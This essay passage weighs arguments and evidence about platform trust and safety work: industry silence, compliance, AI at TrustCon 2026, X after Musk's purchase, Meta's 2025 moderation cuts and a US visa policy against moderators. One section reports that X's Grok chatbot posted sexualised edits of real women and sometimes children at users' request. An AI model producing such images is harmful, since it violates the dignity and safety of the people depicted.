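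Some defenders also argue that trust and safety is good for business. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) quotes a worker who told University of Washington researchers that the field is "a profit enabler", and another who said Coca-Cola won't advertise next to a white supremacist post. Jackson thinks this overestimates the field's influence, because the largest platforms have become more profitable while cutting back. *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (Magid, 2026) reports that an executive of the risk management company Socure told the profession's annual conference that 97% of business leaders saw at least one growth benefit from investing in trust and safety. Socure has an interest in that result, and the figure includes leaders who saw only one benefit, however small. The argument is probably strongest for a new marketplace, where a few frauds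 can drive buyers away, and weakest for a network that people feel unable to leave.

### Why so few workers spoke up

By 2025 the defence of trust and safety had become a painful subject inside the field. Casey Newton, a journalist who had covered moderators sympathetically for years, went to TrustCon that July and asked why no leader had publicly opposed the policy reversals at Meta and elsewhere. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), he wrote that he had waited more than half a year for someone to resign, write an article or talk to a reporter on the record. He said the silence looked to outsiders like "unilateral surrender".

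Charlotte Willner, who runs the professional association and built Facebook's first safety operations team, had opened the conference by saying, without naming any companies, that norms and institutions had proved more fragile than anyone imagined. Most of the panels Newton found covered practical matters, such as checking users' ages and dealing with apps that make fake nude pictures. Willner told him that the point of the industry is that "nobody is supposed to see you".

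Dozens of readers wrote to him, and he published their objections in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Some said he was blaming the wrong people, since executives had made the decisions and the staff were "cogs". Readers also said that workers who spoke out could lose their jobs and might not find others in a shrinking industry. Several doubted that speaking out would change anything. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader writing in a personal capacity, argued that the work succeeds only behind the scenes, where staff interpret difficult cases and press for users' safety within the limits of the political climate.

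Many were also afraid. Several readers mentioned Yoel Roth, who was severely harassed after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety. Masnick's reply to Newton, in Techdirt, centred on Roth. Masnick wrote that when Roth spoke truthfully about his work, people lied about him, published his private details and drove him from his home. Other trust and safety workers, whose job is to assess risks, could see this and decide to keep quiet. The risk of harassment is a good reason for an individual not to speak out, but it doesn't explain why the whole profession should leave its public defence to journalists.

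Some people in the field did speak out. In the same month, Jerrel Peterson, Spotify's director of content policy, said on a podcast that "horror" best described how he felt about the industry's reversals. *Through to Thriving* (Navaroli, 2025) records that he objected most to companies dropping policies without the rigour that had gone into writing them. Alice Hunsberger, head of trust and safety at the moderation company Musubi, said that a company adopting hateful policies should at least measure the effects and "own up to it". Both spoke under their own names, though neither worked for the companies Newton had mainly criticised.

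These accounts suggest that trust and safety staff had less control over speech than Andreessen implies, since executives could easily discard their rules. Stamos describes a similar weakness at Facebook in 2017, when product leaders held the real power and most of the safety staff worked in a part of the company that Zuckerberg did not consider critical. Andreessen could reply that the staff were stronger around 2020, when outside pressure favoured them, and that people who decide what others may post should not be invisible. The organisers of TrustCon closed many sessions to the press in 2025 and 2026, which is understandable after what happened to Roth but makes suspicion of the field harder to dispel. A company could reduce that suspicion without exposing anyone to harassment by publishing its detailed rules and the reasons for its decisions under its own name.

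### Paperwork and state power

Some of the harshest critics of trust and safety want more of it. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, has argued that regulators are turning the work into a compliance function, closer to accounting than to protecting people. Masnick heard her article mentioned so often at a 2025 conference that he called it the event's unofficial article. Citron and Waldman also worry that companies will "replace action with paperwork".

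Waldman described to Jackson how this can happen even in a company that means well. Suppose a law requires a platform to reduce the risk of harassment. An in-house lawyer turns the law into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a list of tasks, and an engineer writes code for one of them. Each interprets the instruction through their own job, so its meaning changes along the way, as in a game of telephone. In the end, a single department may be producing the documents while the product's designers work as they did before. Matheus Bevilacqua, who worked on safety at Uber and Zoom, told Newton that companies now often ask what minimum they must do to avoid a fine.

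Others in the field think regulation is the best thing they have. One worker at a large platform told Newton that the DSA raises minimum standards without stopping platforms from doing more, and that the idealism he missed "did not work". Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people from the industry, said that in a survey from about mid-2024, 84% of its members wanted more regulation of social media. He added that the type of policy matters a great deal. People who join such an institute may be keener on reform than their colleagues.

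Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, finds it odd to fear compliance when Meta has loosened its hate speech rules and teenagers confide in chatbots with tragic results. He blames these harms on companies that don't care enough about the consequences. He also notes that Citron and Waldman support a US bill that would itself require reporting and takedown procedures. His strongest point is that many of the field's achievements depended on social pressure and the threat of regulation, which suggests that companies would have done less without them.

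Jackson concludes that, short of a mass consumer movement, state power may be the only thing that can make the largest companies change. His example is Brazil, where X complied with court orders after the Supreme Court threatened to ban it. He concedes that the state can't be an ally where democracy is collapsing, and that even in healthy democracies many defenders of free expression will be uneasy about relying on it. Masnick thinks Jackson has drawn the wrong lesson, because regulation already diverts safety workers into box-ticking compliance work.

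Masnick, like Andreessen, expects governments to make moderation worse. Jackson shares Andreessen's fear of companies joining with the state, but he thinks this happens when elected governments are too weak to resist very rich companies, whereas Andreessen thinks it happens when officials tell companies what to remove. The Brazilian case shows why neither can dismiss the other's view. A court that can make a platform obey the law can also make it silence someone, and which it does depends on the court.

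### AI at TrustCon 2026

Nearly 1,400 people attended TrustCon in July 2026, and many of them now work on AI. Del Harvey, who once handled abuse at Twitter almost alone and now chairs the professional association, argued there that AI safety is the next evolution of trust and safety and needs the same skills. This is close to Andreessen's claim that the fight over social media has moved to AI, except that Harvey welcomes the move. Her description fits the misuse of AI better than it fits AI systems that do things nobody asked for, because there may then be no abusive user to find.

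David Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, described a precautionary approach at the same session. His staff try to find and address risks before releasing a model, because retraining it later takes time and resources. They consider different kinds of people who might cause harm, from sophisticated criminals to well-meaning users who make mistakes. This approach is milder than the precautionary principle that Andreessen attacks. Anthropic still releases its models and, unlike a regulator, bears the cost of any delay. Orr's argument is also a more modest version of Masnick's, based on the cost of retraining, which the company can measure.

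At the conference, Colton Pond, the Socure executive, told teams to focus less on moderating content and more on bots, fake accounts and false identities, while sparing honest customers unnecessary checks. Andreessen similarly wants people to be able to prove they are real. But identity checks can also silence people, since someone who criticises her government or employer may need to stay anonymous.

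AI is also taking over routine moderation, while people handle specialised judgements and check the quality of its work, according to *Key Learnings from TrustCon 2026* (2026), a conference report by staff of the document-sharing company Scribd. Companies increasingly compare the verdicts of several models, because disagreement often means that a rule is unclear. Publishing clearer versions of such rules could help with the old complaint that they are too vague for users to understand. The report also describes wider use of measures milder than removal, such as limiting a post's reach. Users are less likely to notice these than a removal, and outside the EU they may never learn of them.

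## Three tests: Twitter under Musk, Meta since 2025 and the US visa restrictions

If moderation mostly suppresses legitimate speech, cutting it back should free a good deal of speech and let in little abuse. If it mostly protects users, abuse should rise. Twitter and Meta have both cut moderation, and the US government has gone further by treating moderation work as grounds for refusing a visa. The manifesto can't have caused Twitter's cuts, which began a year before it was published, and there is no sign that it prompted Meta's cuts or the visa policy.

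### Twitter after the sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, on 27 October 2022, with a16z among his investors. He soon laid off much of the trust and safety staff, and in December he disbanded the Trust and Safety Council. Interaksyon's *Hate speech on X surged for at least 8 months* describes the council as a volunteer advisory group, formed in 2016, of human rights leaders and academics.

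The best staffing figures come from answers X had to give Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Between the sale and the end of May 2023, X's worldwide trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30%. X kept most of its outsourced reviewers, but the number of moderators on its own payroll fell by 52%, and the number of trust and safety engineers, who built its tools for finding abuse, fell by 80%.

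X also reinstated thousands of banned users, including some it had banned for online hate, and gave none of them extra scrutiny. B&T's *eSafety Commissioner Slams Twitter/X For Creating “Perfect Storm” For Online Hate* quotes the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, saying it was "almost inevitable" that a platform would become more toxic if it combined such reinstatements with staff cuts.

Her prediction seems to have been right, at least for the first months. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, examined 4.7 million English-language posts from the beginning of 2022 to 9 June 2023, covering almost ten months before the sale and just over seven after it. The rate of hate speech, including homophobic, racist and transphobic slurs, was about 50% higher for several months after the sale than in the months before, according to Scimex's *After Elon Musk took over,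 hate speech increased on X (Twitter)* (2025). Earlier research had found a jump immediately after the sale, but nobody knew whether it would last.

The researchers also tracked inauthentic accounts, the bots and bot-like accounts that people use for spam and manipulation. Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots", but Hickey and colleagues found that their activity did not fall and may have risen. Science Media Centre Spain notes that the possible increase was largest among accounts posting about cryptocurrencies. This result complicates the view that the cuts were a gain for free speech, because few people consider cryptocurrency scams an expression of opinion.

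The hate speech figure depends on which words the researchers counted. The same expert commentary compares it with an earlier paper, *Auditing Elon Musk's impact on hate speech and bots*, and traces the difference in results to a single word, "retarded", which only one of the two word lists included. X has also claimed that exposure to hate speech fell after the sale. Exposure depends on how many people see a post, and X began showing view counts publicly only in December 2022, so outsiders can't directly compare views before and after the sale. X's claim could be true even if hateful posts became more common, for example if the company showed them to fewer people, but only X has the data to prove it.

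Hickey's data also can't show which change was responsible. The layoffs, the returning users and Musk's promises of freer speech all came within a few months, and some people who disliked the new Twitter left. The researchers did not try to count the lawful posts that stayed up because X had become more permissive, which is the benefit Andreessen would want measured. Later evidence is thinner, partly because X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

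### Grok and the limits of deleting posts

Grok, the chatbot built into X, created a problem that moderators could not solve by deleting posts. Around the turn of 2026, users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations.

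The dispute over Grok's altered photographs of strangers was about what people may use a model for, so nobody had to decide whether an opinion was hateful. Engineers can prevent such pictures from being made by changing the model, while moderators can delete them only afterward, perhaps once thousands of people have seen them. More moderators might have removed the pictures sooner, but letting Grok alter strangers' photographs was a product decision, so blaming the layoffs of 2022 would be too simple.

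Andreessen proposes banning new misuses of AI, and the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures, since 2 December 2026. But companies still have to find the people who break such a ban. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for these apps and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies that advertised them.

### What Meta changed

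On 7 January 2025 Meta, with Andreessen on its board, announced that it would moderate less. It replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. It loosened its hate speech rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and now lets users call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Its software would keep looking for the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but Meta would mostly wait for someone to report lesser ones.

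Meta said that its rules had become too restrictive, that fact-checkers had biases of their own, and that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg admitted that, as a trade-off, the company would now catch less of the harmful content on its platforms. Meta has since published figures on both enforcement mistakes and harmful content.

Meta's wrongful removals fell quickly. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes by the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% in the United States by August, and Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes* reports a worldwide reduction of more than 90% by the third quarter.

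These percentages greatly overstate how much Meta's judgement had improved. As Social Media Today pointed out, a company that enforces less will make fewer mistakes. If a platform removes 1,000 posts a week and gets 150 wrong, then cuts its removals to 150 and gets 15 wrong, its mistakes fall by 90%, but its error rate only falls from 15% to 10%. Meta's own figures are somewhat similar. It first estimated that one or two actions in ten were mistakes. In the third quarter of 2025 it reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one action in ten was still wrong, and it counted about 53 million wrongful actions on the two services. Meta may not have calculated the two estimates in the same way, so the real improvement in accuracy is uncertain.

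Users whose harmless posts stay up still benefit, though, whether Meta judged those posts more accurately or never reviewed them. Andreessen could also point to the posts that broke the old rules and are now allowed, which the count of mistakes leaves out.

### Harassment and violent content

The cost is harder to read. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change. Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down* quotes Meta attributing this to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook appears to have risen much more:

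| Period | Share of content views |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

In the third quarter of 2025 Meta changed how it trains reviewers and how they label the samples behind these estimates. Social Media Today quotes the company saying that this largely explains that quarter's rises, including a further rise in harassment on Facebook. The figures before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and the tripling of violent content doesn't establish that moderating less increased it. Since then violent content has fallen and risen back to about where it was, and Meta attributes the latest rise to "real world events". That comparison is also unreliable, because in March 2026 the company said it would start using AI to help measure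 prevalence.

The clearest remaining sign of harm is the small rises in early 2025, before the labelling changed. They are what we would expect from Zuckerberg's trade-off, but with only one quarter of data, a burst of bad news could also explain them.

The fall at the end of 2025 may be more informative. People's exposure to violent content dropped by about a fifth within one quarter, which Meta attributed to adjustments in its detection software. In 2026 nudity on Facebook also fell after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. If Meta's explanations are right, looking harder for abuse reduces what users see, as defenders of moderation say. Meta's mistake rate stayed about the same in late 2025, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled the number of false positives. So a platform may not always have to accept more abuse to make fewer mistakes.

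Prevalence depends on what the rules forbid. It is also an average over everything users look at, most of which is harmless, so it hardly changes when abuse is aimed at a small number of people.

Such an average can hide larger increases in abuse aimed at particular groups. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports on an outside analysis of Facebook and Instagram comments aimed at US lawmakers. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 comments before the change to 7,600 afterwards, expressions of hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900. The analysis attributes the increases to Meta cutting back on proactive enforcement.

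These are raw counts, which would have risen if lawmakers had simply received more comments in a turbulent year. But more comments alone should have multiplied each kind of abuse by about the same amount. Bullying grew about two and a half times, and threats and hate more than four times, so something else probably contributed, perhaps weaker moderation or angrier politics. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would need comments to the same lawmakers on a platform that had not changed its rules.

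There is some evidence that Meta has made fewer moderation mistakes, which supports the critics of moderation, and some that abuse has increased, which supports its defenders. The evidence for fewer mistakes is stronger, but almost all of it comes from Meta, which chose the policy and wants it to look successful.

### A visa policy against "censorship"

The third case concerns the workers themselves. In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that he would refuse visas to foreigners who censor Americans. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (2025), he accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents over whom they had no authority. His examples, according to CP24's *US to issue visa bans for foreign nationals who censor Americans* (2025), were arrest warrants for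 posts made on US soil and demands that American platforms adopt global moderation policies. This is close to the danger Andreessen described at Stanford, of governments working through companies, except that these governments are foreign. In July the State Department used the policy against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and their family members.

In December it applied the policy to a much larger group. An internal cable told consular officers to search the work histories and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The officers were to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation, countering misinformation, compliance, or trust and safety. WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’* quotes the instruction to pursue a finding of ineligibility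 against anyone "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship". The listed fields cover far more than disputed speech, including work against fraud and child abuse.

Three days after the cable, the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and on 23 December he barred five Europeans from the United States. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans* records the charge that they had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms".

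Only one of the five, the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, had held government power over platforms. He wrote to Musk in 2024 warning of penalties under European law. The others ran non-profit organisations. Imran Ahmed's group reports on online hate and presses advertisers to respond, and Clare Melford's group rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse get posts removed. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Rubio had already declared him deportable, but a court temporarily blocked his detention.

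### The ruling of July 2026

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. He found in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the coalition was likely to show that the policy violated the First Amendment.

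The government argued that the policy applied only to people who help foreign governments censor Americans. Its lawyer told the court that someone who simply advocates content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". Boasberg agreed that such a limit would matter a great deal but found that the State Department had not kept to it. The department had not linked any of the non-profit leaders to the use of foreign state power, and its cable told officers to look for people with ordinary jobs. When Boasberg asked about the five Europeans, the lawyer said it would not be fair to judge the policy by them, although the department had publicly presented them as examples of it.

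He then asked whether the policy favoured one side of a debate. It puts a foreigner's visa at risk if she calls for more moderation, but not if she calls for less. That is viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. He wrote that calling the disfavoured side "censorship" made no difference, because the debate is about whether moderation is censorship.

Finally, Boasberg weighed the policy's lawful uses against its unlawful ones, because a court can suspend a whole policy on free speech grounds only if the unlawful uses are substantial by comparison. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech. The Brazilian case fitted that description, and Breton's fitted it less clearly, if at all. But he found few other examples. The State Department had reportedly looked for evidence that EU countries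 were using the DSA to censor online content and found none.

The court relied on sworn statements from the coalition and people in its field to assess the policy's effects, not on a count of refused visas. Members had removed their names from the coalition's website, stopped attending meetings and avoided travel, and the coalition had suspended its events in the United States. These witnesses had an interest in the outcome, and fear is harder to verify than a refusal. Boasberg still thought the reaction was predictable, because Rubio had warned others doing the same work to "reverse course" or face the same treatment. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had not shown a similar link between what officials did and how others responded.

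The ruling is preliminary and does not decide whether the government may exclude or deport any particular person. Fragomen's *Federal District Court Temporarily Stays State Department Policy on Visa Applicants* (2026) explains that it covers every visa applicant and visa holder in the affected fields, including those outside the coalition, though consular officers may still review applicants' social media. The law firm expected the State Department to appeal. The Knight Institute, which represents the coalition, listed no appeal among the court filings in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) as of late October, when the two sides were still arguing over a request to clarify the order.

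### State control from the other direction

Someone who fears state control over speech can consistently support the policy as Rubio announced it and oppose what it became. A government protects private choice when it stops foreign officials from dictating American platforms' rules. When it punishes a researcher for advising those platforms to remove more, it uses state power to influence the advice they receive and therefore the content they carry. The administration accepted the principle of protecting platforms' private choice at home in its consent decree of March 2026, but that same month the coalition had to sue the State Department over its threats to people who advise and study the platforms.

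Masnick (2026), in *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US*, argues that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected expression, so Rubio is the censor. That is right in the constitutional sense, but the case against the policy doesn't depend on it. Even someone who thinks Meta censored its users for years can object to a government that decides who may enter the country by which side of the argument they take.

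The visa policy also widened, much as Andreessen says restrictions on speech do. In May 2025 Rubio spoke of applying it to foreign officials, and by December his department was screening engineers for past work in trust and safety and trying to deport a man over his group's research and campaigning. But the policy began as a measure against censorship, and a court suspended it about seven months after the December cable.
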